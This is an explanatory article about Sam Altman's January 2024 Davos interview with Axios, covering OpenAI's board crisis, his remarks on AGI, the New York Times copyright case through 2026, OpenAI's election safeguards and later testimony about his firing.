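# Sam Altman's interview with Ina Fried at Axios House, Davos, January 2024

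## OpenAI's board crisis and Altman's week in Davos

Ina Fried, a journalist at the American news outlet Axios, interviewed Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, on Wednesday 17 January 2024 in Davos, the Swiss resort that hosts the World Economic Forum's annual meeting of business and political leaders. They spoke at Axios House, a venue Axios had rented for its own events outside the Forum's official programme. *Altman says ChatGPT will have to evolve in “uncomfortable” ways* (Axios, 2024), a short news article that quotes Altman in fragments, is the main record of the interview. He spoke about OpenAI's next model, AI that gives different people different answers, elections, military use, the copyright suit brought by The New York Times, and the board of directors that had fired him two months earlier. Fried regularly wrote the outlet's AI newsletter, *Axios AI+*, but her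 colleague Morrone (2024) filled in that day and led with the interview.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it restructured to raise money from investors, whose returns were capped, while the nonprofit stayed in charge. It became famous through ChatGPT, a chatbot it released in late 2022. ChatGPT runs on large language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce language. OpenAI's latest model in January 2024 was GPT-4, released the previous March. Microsoft was the company's main backer. Pringle's *Sam Altman admits being pushed out of OpenAI was ‘wild’* (2024) put its reported investment at more than $13 billion, and The Economist's *The Sam and Satya show* (2024) put its reported stake at 49%. Microsoft held an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology and was building it into products such as Word and Windows.

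### The firing and the return

Despite the investors' money, the nonprofit's directors controlled OpenAI, and the independent directors held no shares in the company. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an OpenAI post from February 2023, Altman wrote that the nonprofit could override any for-profit interest, and could even cancel the company's obligations to its shareholders if safety required it. Mollman (2023) explained in *Elon Musk warns ‘something scared’ OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever* that the directors could also dismiss the chief executive, for instance if they thought he was bringing dangerous AI to market too fast.

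OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. In the statement OpenAI (2023) published that day, the board wrote that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", that this had hindered its work, and that it no longer had confidence in his leadership. Four directors remained: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as its chairman but expected him to stay at the company. Fortune (2023) reported that Brockman resigned within hours.

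Investors and some staff spent the weekend trying to get Altman back, but the board refused. Late on Sunday 19 November it replaced Murati with a second interim chief, Emmett Shear, who had run the video-streaming service Twitch. The next day Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and a group of OpenAI employees would join Microsoft, according to The Economist's *Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split in the tech world*.

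OpenAI later said that its staff broke the deadlock. More than 700 employees signed an open letter threatening to resign and follow Altman and Brockman unless both came back. Murati's name came first and Sutskever's was close behind, which was odd because he had sat on the board that fired Altman and had delivered the news to him. On Monday 20 November, Sutskever wrote on X, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions."

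Early on Wednesday 22 November, Gordon (2023) reported in *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* that Altman was returning under new directors. OpenAI formalised the arrangement a week later. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software firm Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary, joined the board. D'Angelo was the only member of the old board to stay, and Microsoft gained a non-voting observer. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, but Altman told staff that he and Sutskever were discussing how Sutskever could continue working at OpenAI. Axios later wrote that Sutskever had "resigned", which goes further than OpenAI's announcement.

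The public still did not know what the board thought Altman had been less than candid about. Reuters had reported that several OpenAI researchers sent the board a letter about a new AI that they thought could threaten humanity, and OpenAI then acknowledged a project called Q* to its staff. Days after Altman's return, Mollman still called the reasons for his firing a mystery. In its January article, Axios attributed the conflict to an internal debate over growth versus guardrails. This common reading may have been fair, but the board's statement contained no complaint about safety or speed. Taylor and Summers had hired two lawyers from WilmerHale to review what had happened, and the review was still going on when Altman went to Davos.

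### Four appearances in three days

It was Altman's first time at the meeting, and he drew what Chan and Keaten (2024), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s board was ‘sort of just neglected’*, described as "rock star crowds". The mood was less giddy than the year before, when ChatGPT had been the novelty; The Washington Post's *The Davos Elite Embraced AI in 2023. Now They Fear It* (2024) found excitement about profits mixed with a more sober view of the risks. Altman spoke in public at least four times, and later accounts easily run the occasions together:

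- On Tuesday 16 January Brad Stone of Bloomberg interviewed him at Bloomberg House, a date that Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says We Still Don’t Know How Much Energy AI Will Need* (2024) fixes. Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, sat beside him.
- On Wednesday 17 January he spoke to Fried at Axios House.
- On the same Wednesday Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, interviewed him together with Nadella. It was the two men's first joint public appearance since the firing.
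- On Thursday 18 January he joined a panel on the Forum's own programme, "Technology in a Turbulent World", with the CNN host Fareed Zakaria in the chair. Whiting (2024), in *Davos 2024*, lists the others: Marc Benioff of Salesforce, Julie Sweet of Accenture, Albert Bourla of Pfizer and Jeremy Hunt, then Britain's finance minister.

Interviewers kept asking Altman about the November board crisis, and his patience varied. At Bloomberg House he said that the news had left him "super confused" and that he had not thought seriously about going back until some board members called the next morning. "The board did have all of the power there," he added. When Stone kept asking, Altman questioned whether people really wanted to hear about the "soap opera" when they could be discussing what AI was going to do. He said he wanted to get a full board in place first and then look at OpenAI's legal structure.

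He was more forthcoming on the Thursday panel, with less than a minute left. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, which speech-recognition software produced and which may contain errors, Altman said that OpenAI had known its board was too small and short of experience but had "sort of just neglected it" in a wild year. He also said that when the directors asked if he would discuss returning, he first said no because he was angry. Neither remark bears on the board's charge that he had not been candid, though a small and inexperienced board might help explain why the dismissal went badly.

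### What Altman said about AGI

Altman preferred to talk about artificial general intelligence, or AGI. OpenAI's charter, the statement of principles that the board was there to uphold, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is based on what a system can do in the economy, not whether it thinks or feels. It does not specify how much work counts as "most", or whether physical work counts. In his February 2023 post Altman described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", and in Davos he told Minton Beddoes that nobody agreed any more on what the term meant. Aidan Gomez, who ran the AI start-up Cohere, complained that same week that AGI was "super vaguely defined", according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Washington.

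Under OpenAI's arrangements, its board would decide when the company had attained AGI, and Microsoft's licence, which covered only earlier technology, would not include such a system. VentureBeat, a technology news site, attributed this rule to OpenAI's charter, as did Minton Beddoes when she raised it with the two men on stage, but the charter has no clause about Microsoft or about who declares AGI. Altman did not dispute the rule itself. He answered that the board would at some point sit down and reconsider, and that OpenAI hoped to keep selling its products. On whether a future board might spring a surprise, he said, "I believe in learning lessons early, when the stakes are relatively low."

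Altman had already said at Bloomberg House that AGI could come in the "reasonably close-ish future" but would "change the world much less than we all think", and that the same was true of jobs. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-4 is just a preview*, he expected a smaller upheaval than he had once assumed. He thought people would do more and expect more of one another rather than run out of things to do.

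Those lines spread widely, usually without the rest of the interview. Altman also told Stone that progress in AI was exponential, that people are bad at picturing exponential progress, and that GPT-4 was best seen as a preview. He asked his listeners to imagine each coming model improving on the last by as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. He thought AI would use so much electricity that the world would need a breakthrough in clean energy. These claims are hard to reconcile with his forecast that the technology would change the world "much less" than people think, unless people were expecting enormous change. He didn't say how much change they expected, so the forecast is difficult to check.

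Altman told The Economist that progress towards AGI was "surprisingly continuous", and compared it to the iPhone, where no single new model was a great leap but the latest is vastly different from the first. His best-known remark of the week followed from this. VentureBeat quotes him as saying that when AGI comes, people will "freak out for two weeks" and then return to their ordinary human concerns. The Economist printed it as "a two-week freakout", after which people get on with their lives. In *Different views*, the columnist John Ivison instead reports Altman as saying that there had already been a two-week freak-out, over GPT-4, and that people were now asking why it was so slow. Ivison does not make clear at which event Altman said this. Quite possibly Altman said both things, and was predicting how quickly people would get used to AGI from how quickly they got used to GPT-4. If so,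 GPT-4 is weak evidence for the forecast, because by Altman's own account it was a tool that "did not change the world", while AGI by OpenAI's definition would do most of the world's paid work better than people.

### Had the tone softened?

VentureBeat described Altman in Davos as "noticeably softened" and "far less prophetic". It compared his remarks with the February 2023 post, in which he wrote that "a misaligned superintelligent AGI could cause grievous harm to the world". (A misaligned system pursues aims its makers did not intend.) It also noted that most of the directors who would have decided when OpenAI had reached AGI were no longer on the board. CNBC also wrote that Altman had "changed his tune", and noted that in 2023 he had told ABC News that he and his company were a little scared of what they were making.

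The forecast that AGI will arrive gradually and disrupt daily life less than people imagine conflicts less than it seems to with warnings about misuse or misalignment. The forecast describes the ordinary course of events, while the warnings are about how bad the worst outcomes could be, and those outcomes don't depend on a sudden arrival. On the Thursday panel, Hunt raised the case of a rogue actor using AI to build nuclear weapons. That danger could appear even if AI progressed gradually, in a year when most people noticed nothing unusual about their jobs.

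Altman had been both warning about AI and playing it down for a year. In January 2023 he told an audience in San Francisco that the worst case for AI was "lights-out for all of us", Fortune reported. That month he also played down the coming GPT-4, saying that people were "begging to be disappointed", as quoted in OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says human-level AI is coming*. He did both again in the February post, where he argued for a gradual transition over a sudden one, called the first AGI "just a point along the continuum of intelligence", and promised that OpenAI would operate as if the risks were existential. The sentence about grievous harm refers to superintelligence, a stage beyond the first AGI, whereas the two-week freak-out was a prediction about the first AGI.

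On the panel, the day after VentureBeat's article, Zakaria asked Altman why Elon Musk and others who feared AI were wrong. Altman replied that he did not think they were "guaranteed to be wrong", and that the technology "could go very wrong". He said OpenAI's methods of alignment, the work of getting a model to follow a chosen set of values, had improved greatly between GPT-3 and GPT-4. But he did not think they would carry over to much more powerful systems, and said "we're going to need to invent new things". He thought it would be harder to settle who gets to choose the values, and how that should work in different countries, than to solve the technical problem. He also said that with every step towards very powerful AI, "everybody's character gets like, plus 10 crazy points". He expected the strain on everyone involved to grow as AGI came nearer, and called OpenAI's crisis a "microcosm"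 of it.

Altman still gave the warning, but VentureBeat was right that something had changed. In February 2023 he wrote that the world after AGI "could become extremely different from how it is today", and that even a slow transition would probably go quickly in its final stages. In Davos he stressed how little people would notice. He attributed the shift to experience, saying in a remark Ivison quotes that AI had turned out to be "much more of a tool than I expected". VentureBeat hinted that a new board and an audience of business leaders were other reasons, but its only evidence was the timing.

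He also did not tell that audience that AGI's mild arrival and the grievous harm might come at different stages, so a chief executive who heard only the Bloomberg interview could reasonably have been reassured. He drew the distinction openly at a New York Times conference in December 2024. According to The Verge's *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI*, he said that AGI would come sooner than most people thought and matter much less, and that many of the safety concerns OpenAI and others had raised "actually don't come at the AGI moment".

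## What Altman told Axios on 17 January 2024

Altman's interview was part of a lunchtime reception on AI at Axios House. The American chip maker Qualcomm sponsored the event and had a slot on stage for its president, Cristiano Amon. Axios (2024) named two other guests: Alex Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir, and Eva Maydell, a member of the European Parliament. Fried shared the interviewing with two colleagues, Mike Allen and Ryan Heath.

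Fried streamed the interview to Instagram through the camera in her Ray-Ban Meta smart glasses. Heath had suggested it that morning, and she had a few minutes of training. In a newsletter three days later, Axios (2024) reported that Altman called it "a little weird" and "very strange, for what it's worth". Fried also found it odd, recalling in Axios' *Test-driving Meta's Ray-Bans, with added AI smarts* (2024) that anything she looked at, including her notes, could have ended up in the broadcast.

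Axios published only fragments of the interview in writing and directed readers to its Instagram account for the full stream. No official transcript seems to exist. A narrated summary on the video site Dailymotion fills some gaps with what appear to be clips of Altman speaking, but the narrator's paraphrases of him are unreliable.

Axios's own quotations are not always exact either. The newsletter Morrone sent that day quotes Altman as wishing for "an easy answer" to one question, while the Axios article has "an easy yes or no answer". The newsletter also misprints "killed on sight" as "killed on site". These differences do not change the meaning, but the newsletter also leaves out his answer on military use and his remark that the next model was his top priority. Neither version includes a forecast of when AGI would arrive, which he discussed elsewhere that week.

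### Smarter models

Altman said the most important thing about AI was "just that it gets smarter". He cared less about new features, such as a model's ability to handle another kind of input, than about whether "the generalized intelligence keeps increasing". He called this the "higher order bit", a programmer's term for a digit in a binary number that counts for more than the digits after it. He also thought this increase in intelligence was one of the few things that made AI "totally different from any previous kind of technology".

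Altman said that launching the next model was his top priority and that he thought it would probably be called GPT-5. He said it "will be able to do a lot, lot more" than existing models. On Dailymotion, the phrase follows a comparison of earlier models, in which GPT-2 couldn't do very much, GPT-3 could do more, and GPT-4 could do a lot more. The comparison doesn't specify how much more, and Axios printed no release date or task that the model should be able to do, so almost any improvement would have proved him right.

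As an everyday example, Altman said people might soon ask their computer for the day's most important emails and get a summary from the AI. In the corresponding clip, the user also asks the AI to reply to them all. Altman advised chief executives who were unsure how to use AI to start by making their own internal workflow more efficient.

Altman said AI would "help vastly accelerate the rate of scientific discovery", and in the clip he called this the most important thing it will do for us. He did not expect it in 2024, "but when it happens, it's a big, big deal".

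### Different answers for different users

Altman expected future products to allow "quite a lot of individual customization", which he said would "make a lot of people uncomfortable". AI would give users different answers depending on their values and possibly, Axios added, their country. When Fried asked directly about countries, Altman said answers would "be different for users with different values" and the countries issue was "somewhat less important". But in one clip he said there would be "versions by countries, different cultures, individual people". He seems to have expected both kinds of customization, with personal settings accounting for most of the differences.

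Users choose their own settings, whereas a government might demand a national version that its citizens never asked for. In his best-known example, Altman told Fried that the answer would be no "if the country said, you know, all gay people should be killed on sight". The original article places this among his remarks on answers that vary with culture, which makes it look like a limit on what ChatGPT would say. A week later, Axios' *AI's next fight is over whose values it should hold* (2024) reported that Altman was explaining that OpenAI would refuse to enter a market only in extreme cases. He added that many governments had "different beliefs than us" but that OpenAI could still find "enough common ground" with them.

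The example therefore shows where OpenAI would do business, and few governments would fail such an extreme test. It doesn't show how OpenAI would respond to the demands Axios thought more likely, such as limits on criticizing the government or discussing its political rivals. Altman said only that a different culture might accept things he personally disagreed with, and that a toolmaker had to be "somewhat uncomfortable" with some uses of its tools.

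Alexandra Reeve Givens, who ran the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Axios in Davos that the public could not see how AI companies made such decisions or who they consulted. She agreed that one set of values was unlikely to suit the whole world, but thought openness was especially important in countries known to violate human rights. Karp, who spoke at the same event as Altman, took a harder line, and Axios quoted him as wanting some tech companies to be told that "you cannot work in America and with their adversaries".

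### Elections and military use

Altman admitted that he was nervous about AI's effect on the more than 60 elections due around the world in 2024. "I think it's good that we're nervous about this," he said, according to a Washington Post report that IOL carried. He wanted to avoid "fighting the last war" on misinformation. He had used much the same line at Bloomberg House the day before, according to a Bloomberg story on TechCentral.

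OpenAI had announced election protections that Monday, including a commitment to help people recognise images from DALL-E, its image generator. But it had fewer than 1,000 employees, and far fewer people working on elections than Meta or TikTok. Altman did not say how many, and argued that team size was a poor measure. He had a point, since a chatbot maker does not have to police billions of public posts. But the Post had found the year before that OpenAI was not enforcing its existing policy on political targeting, which was already a familiar problem.

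Altman said that OpenAI had decided to allow military use because it wanted to support the US government, but that there were "a lot of things that we have to start slowly on". OpenAI had recently removed the words "military and warfare" from its usage policy. According to Ben's Bites' *Key statements from OpenAI at WEF Davos*, which paraphrases the Bloomberg interview, the company wanted to make clear that it could work with the US military on open-source cybersecurity software and on preventing suicide among veterans.

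Axios left out the one firm limit Altman gave. In the Dailymotion clip, he says OpenAI doesn't want its models to "make kill decisions", but that "there's a lot of other stuff that the military does that's quite important". That limit is narrow and would not obviously rule out a model that recommends targets and leaves the decision to an officer. Altman's answer about the military is all Axios reported about OpenAI's work for governments.

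### Sutskever, outside investments and the board

Altman had no news on whether Sutskever would return to a senior role, and said he "isn't sure on the exact status" of Sutskever's employment, a strange thing for a chief executive to say about his chief scientist. His uncertainty also shows that Axios's word "resigned" was too strong. VentureBeat's *In Davos, Sam Altman softens tone on AGI* called Sutskever's role at OpenAI unclear, and two months later Brownell (2024), in *'Shockingly painful'*, still described him as chief scientist.

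Axios also raised Altman's outside interests, which ranged from nuclear fusion to chip-making and had many people wondering whether he was paying enough attention to OpenAI. "OpenAI is what I am doing," he replied. He called it a "misrepresentation" to say that he was working on projects that did not support the company, though he continued to back start-ups he had funded before he joined. His reply addresses the concern about distraction but raises a possible conflict of interest. If his projects support OpenAI by selling it the electricity or chips it needs, he could have an interest on both sides of the deal.

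Altman said his lesson from being fired and rehired was "Don't let important but not urgent problems fester." Asked what else he would take from 2023 into 2024, he joked, "I learned something about board members." Chan and Keaten reported that he said on the Forum's panel the next day that the board "had gotten too small", which suggests he had its empty seats in mind. Filling them is rarely urgent, but by November 2023 the board was small enough that four directors could dismiss him.

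### The New York Times lawsuit

The New York Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement on 27 December 2023, three weeks before the interview. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI defends itself* (2024) recounts that the newspaper attached 100 examples of articles that it said ChatGPT had reproduced in response to its prompts. The newspaper sought "billions of dollars in statutory and actual damages". US law allows up to $150,000 for each wilful violation, TVNewsCheck noted, and a court could also order OpenAI to shut down a model trained on infringing copies.

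OpenAI answered with a blog post, which *OpenAI accuses New York Times of 'not telling the full story'* (Metz, 2024) reported on 8 January. OpenAI argued that training was fair use. This American doctrine lets people reuse copyrighted material without permission for certain purposes, such as research, teaching and commentary. The company still offered publishers an opt-out "because it's the right thing to do". It called regurgitation, in which a model repeats its training text word for word, a "rare bug".

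The Times's lawyer, Ian Crosby, replied to the post before Altman reached Davos. "The blog concedes that OpenAI used The Times's work," he said in a statement quoted in PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*. He accused OpenAI and Microsoft of using the paper's journalism to build substitutes for it without permission or payment, which he said was "not fair use by any measure."

At Axios House, Altman defended OpenAI's licensing deals with publishers including the Associated Press and Axel Springer, the German owner of Politico and Business Insider. He said OpenAI did not need New York Times content to build successful models. According to Benzinga's *Sam Altman at Davos* (2024), he also said OpenAI was happy to include the paper's data if the Times wished, but "as these models get smarter and better at reasoning, we need less training data". He made the same case at Bloomberg House, saying, "We do not want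 to train on the New York Times data", according to GigaLaw's *OpenAI CEO Says, 'We Do Not Want to Train'*. On the Thursday panel, he said of any one training source that "it doesn't move the needle for us that much", according to PYMNTS.

Altman may well have been right that OpenAI could do without any single newspaper, but whether it could do without all of them is a harder question. When Fried asked if he would oversee a model that used only licensed and truly public-domain content, he avoided answering, saying, "I wish I had an easy yes or no answer." OpenAI had told the UK Parliament that it could not train AI without copyrighted material, according to CryptoRank's *OpenAI claims New York Times was in partnership talks prior to lawsuit*. The two positions can both be true, because OpenAI could drop any one publisher but not every publisher at once. That helps it bargain with each of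 them, but does not show that the copying was lawful.

Altman said OpenAI could respect an opt-out, but other sites had "copied and not attributed" Times articles across the web, and the company could not avoid training on those copies. A publisher can opt out through robots.txt, a file on its website that lists which crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, should stay away. The file covers only the publisher's own site, so a crawler can still collect an article that someone else has reposted. If the repost doesn't name the Times, OpenAI may have no easy way to recognise it. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI claims New York Times was in partnership talks prior to lawsuit* reported that OpenAI believed the regurgitated text came from old articles that other sites had republished.

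An opt-out also comes too late for a model that has already been trained. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, OpenAI said the Times had opted out only in August 2023, five months after the release of GPT-4. Altman could still offer a promise about output. In the Dailymotion clips, he says that "no matter what we train on", OpenAI doesn't want to regurgitate anyone's copyrighted content, and that it has made "huge amounts of progress".

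On the Thursday panel, Altman distinguished between displaying news and training on it. According to Whiting, he said that if a user asked what had happened at Davos that day, OpenAI would like to show material from the Times or another publication, link to it and pay for it. For training, he hoped to find new ways to pay people who taught the models, based on the success of that teaching. He compared this to paying a physics textbook's author when someone teaches from the book.

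### The case in 2026

In March 2025 the judge narrowed the suit but let it go forward, OPB's *Judge allows New York Times copyright case against OpenAI to go forward* (2025) reported. The court has since combined it with suits by other news publishers. Together the suits cover more than 10.8 million works, about 6 million of them Times articles, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026). In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI for withholding evidence, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026) reported. On 4 September OpenAI, Microsoft and the publishers each asked Judge Sidney Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial.

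OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) supports Altman on regurgitation. OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 instances of word-for-word copying from the publishers' works. The publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts to try to make the models reproduce the works, and got parts of fewer than 2.6% of those they targeted. OpenAI also argues that it did not harm the market for current news, since two-thirds of the Times articles at issue date from before 1981. But a low rate of regurgitation does not settle whether OpenAI needed permission to copy the articles for training.

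Altman's account of stray copies looks incomplete. OpenAI acknowledges that it trained on a filtered version of Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of billions of web pages, and that some of those pages contained news articles. But the publishers say it also obtained the New York Times Annotated Corpus, a research collection of more than 1.8 million articles from 1987 to 2007, whose licence allowed only non-commercial linguistic education, research and technology development. If OpenAI trained its commercial models on that collection, unattributed copies around the web were not its only source of Times articles.

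Much now depends on whether ChatGPT competes with the newspapers. The New York Times argues in its *Third Amended Complaint* (2026) that the models' outputs "compete with and closely mimic the inputs used to train them". OpenAI relies on two California rulings that training by Anthropic and Meta was fair use. The Times replies that the plaintiffs in those cases had not shown that AI outputs competed with their work, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). The US Justice Department backed OpenAI. Axios had its own licensing deal with OpenAI by then and disclosed it in the article.

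OpenAI also uses the opt-out in its defense against the publishers. ChatGPT can now visit web pages to answer a question, and OpenAI argues that the Times gave implied permission for these visits because it knew how to block them in spring 2023 but waited nearly a year to do so. The argument suits browsing better than training, because a block on the Times's own site can stop ChatGPT from visiting it, but by Altman's own account an opt-out cannot keep copies elsewhere out of the training data. OpenAI further argues that browsing is fair use because ChatGPT takes facts from the pages and writes its own answers. In Davos, Altman had spoken of paying publishers to display their work. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the Wikimedia Foundation, in a filing that supports neither side, considers training probably fair use but fetching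 web pages and reproducing them in answers probably not.

Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments* reported that the publishers have asked Stein not to rule that training is fair use. On 30 October OpenAI published excerpts from 20 briefs supporting its side and accused the Times of seeking "an undeserved payday". According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026), Stein had not ruled by 2 November, and the final written replies were due on 6 November. As of December 2026, he has most likely still not ruled, and any trial would come in 2027 at the earliest.

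## After the interview: the 2024 elections and the dispute over Altman's firing

### OpenAI's election measures

OpenAI published its plan for the year's elections two days before Altman told Fried he was nervous about them. OpenAI (2024) barred developers from using its models to build chatbots that posed as candidates or government bodies. It also barred applications that discouraged people from voting or misled them about when, where or whether they could vote. It barred applications for political campaigning and lobbying because it did not yet know how good its tools were at tailoring persuasion to individuals.

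DALL-E already refused to depict real people, including candidates. OpenAI adopted an industry standard for attaching cryptographically signed information about an image's origin to DALL-E files. A screenshot doesn't preserve that information, so OpenAI was also testing a tool to recognise DALL-E images from the picture itself. In the United States, ChatGPT would refer people to CanIVote.org, a site run by the National Association of Secretaries of State, when they asked where or how to vote. OpenAI made a similar arrangement for the European Parliament elections that June.

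On 8 November 2024, three days after the US election, OpenAI published figures on how ChatGPT had handled it. In the month before the election, about 1 million ChatGPT responses directed people to CanIVote.org, and ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, JD Vance, Joe Biden or Tim Walz. On election day and the day after, about 2 million responses told people looking for results to check news sources such as the Associated Press and Reuters. These figures don't show how well the safeguards worked. They don't include how many people followed the links or how many of the image requests were jokes, and OpenAI gave no estimate of how many requests got past the filter.

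The company also looked for covert influence operations, in which governments or other groups try to sway opinion while hiding who they are. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) reported five in the three months to May. In August the company banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to write about the US presidential campaign and other topics, according to its *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024). By the autumn it had disrupted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks that year, a total quoted in The Independent's *ChatGPT is being used to disrupt elections around the world, OpenAI warns*, though not all of them concerned elections. OpenAI said it had seen no US election operation use its models to go viral or build a lasting audience.

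This record partly supports Altman's argument that team size is a poor measure. Software can refuse a quarter of a million image requests without anyone reading them, and one agreement with election officials can improve a million answers. Covert operations are different because investigators have to work out that scattered accounts belong together and who is behind them. More investigators would presumably find more, and OpenAI's totals exclude whatever its staff missed. The Decoder's *OpenAI's ChatGPT election query redirects highlight concerns over AI's factual reliability* reported that the company did not answer repeated questions about how it moderated custom political versions of ChatGPT. Altman may be right that results matter more than headcount, but outsiders could check very few of the results.

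### Fakes, chatbots and voters

Many Americans shared Altman's nervousness. A Pew poll cited by Greene et al. (2025) found that 57% were very or extremely concerned that organisations would use AI to spread fake or misleading information during the 2024 campaign.

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton University computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed all 78 cases of AI use that the magazine WIRED had collected from elections around the world in 2024. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. These included parodies, factual errors by chatbots, and campaigns using AI openly, for example to translate a speech. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis cloned it so that he could speak to voters.

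For each of the other 39 cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that producing something similar without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. A voice actor could have recorded the best-known American fake, a robocall in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice told people in New Hampshire not to vote. They also cite a News Literacy Project count in which "cheap fakes", such as misleadingly cut or slowed-down videos, were seven times as common in the US election as AI-generated content. They argue that misinformation is limited by the difficulty of reaching people who are willing to believe it, and that AI does little to change that. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* likewise argues that people have overestimated AI's effect on election results.

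Altman had warned against "fighting the last war" on misinformation, but most of the deception that people caught in 2024 could have appeared in earlier elections. That doesn't prove that AI had little influence. WIRED's list contains only what somebody noticed and reported, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that it may have many gaps. The German Marshall Fund, which began counting in September 2023, listed 133 deepfakes. Fakes that circulate in private message groups are easy to miss, and so are those good enough to pass as real. A count of fakes also doesn't measure how many people saw each one or whether it changed anyone's vote. These gaps are not evidence that AI had a large effect, and a long list of fakes would not have proved that it did.

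AI can also influence voters through private conversations, which a list of deepfakes would not include. Hause Lin and colleagues tested this kind of influence in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in Nature in December 2025. About two months before the 2024 election, they had roughly 2,300 Americans chat with a language model that argued for either Harris or Trump. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the chatbots shifted opposition voters by about 10 points.

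These are substantial effects for a single conversation, at least in the two smaller countries. But the participants had agreed to take part in a study, whereas a real campaign would first have to persuade its opponents' supporters to talk to its chatbot. The experiment suggests that Altman's warning may apply better to later elections than to those of 2024. It also supports OpenAI's decision to restrict campaign applications before it knew how persuasive they were.

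Chatbots can mislead voters by accident, too. Axios' *OpenAI readies cyber, misinformation defenses ahead of elections* (2026) reported that AI companies faced widespread criticism in 2024 for their chatbots' inaccurate and misleading answers. By the US midterms of November 2026, voters were turning to chatbots for information and candidates, especially Republicans, were using AI in their campaigns.

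OpenAI did more to prepare for the 2026 midterms than it had for the 2024 elections. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes live vote counts from the Associated Press inside ChatGPT and voting information compiled with state and local officials. The company also added to its images an invisible watermark that can survive a screenshot. Requests for pictures of election interference now produced cartoons instead of realistic images. OpenAI offered its cyber-defence tools free to registered makers of voting systems and to state election authorities.

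OpenAI still banned political advertising and mass-produced campaign messages, but explicitly let campaigns use its tools for internal briefings, translation and everyday writing. This distinction may be hard to enforce, since a staff member can draft one message with ChatGPT and send it to a million people by other means. It is still unclear how well the measures worked in November.

### The review, and Toner's account

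In Davos, Altman said very little about why the board had fired him, and the law firm WilmerHale was still investigating. OpenAI announced the firm's findings on 8 March 2024. After reading more than 30,000 documents and interviewing dozens of people, WilmerHale attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board. It found that the directors had acted within their powers but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that the decision had not arisen from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. Altman rejoined the board, and Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo joined as new directors. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so the public still could not judge what had caused the breakdown in trust.

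Sutskever, whose position Altman had been unable to explain to Fried, left OpenAI in May 2024. He later testified that he left because he had "a big new vision, and it felt more suitable for a new company". That company, Safe Superintelligence, does AI research.

Two weeks after he left, Toner gave the first detailed account from a director who had voted for the firing. She said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She also said Altman had not told the directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested in other AI companies, and had several times given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. According to Toner, he had then misled other directors while trying to push her off the board over a research paper she had co-written.

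Taylor, the new chair, said he was disappointed that Toner was still revisiting these matters, and cited the review's finding that the board had not fired Altman over safety concerns. Altman said he disagreed significantly with Toner's recollection. OpenAI had already described his ownership of the fund as a temporary legal arrangement that gave him no financial interest in it. That explanation may resolve the suspicion that he profited, but it doesn't address the complaint that he should have told the directors about his ownership.

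Altman wrote about his firing again in *Reflections*, a January 2025 post on his personal blog. He called the firing a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, himself included, and said he wished he had done things differently, without specifying what.

### Testimony in Musk's lawsuit

Much of what the public now knows about the firing came out through a lawsuit by Elon Musk, which required people who had been vague in public to answer questions under oath. Musk co-founded OpenAI, gave it about $38 million, and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued Altman, OpenAI, Brockman and Microsoft, claiming that they had betrayed the company's charitable purpose and enriched themselves. OpenAI argued that Musk, who had his own AI company, xAI, was trying to hinder a competitor.

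Sutskever testified under oath in a pretrial deposition on 1 October 2025. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* shows that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors, who had asked him for evidence. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting his executives against one another. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions about removing him, he would "find a way to make them disappear".

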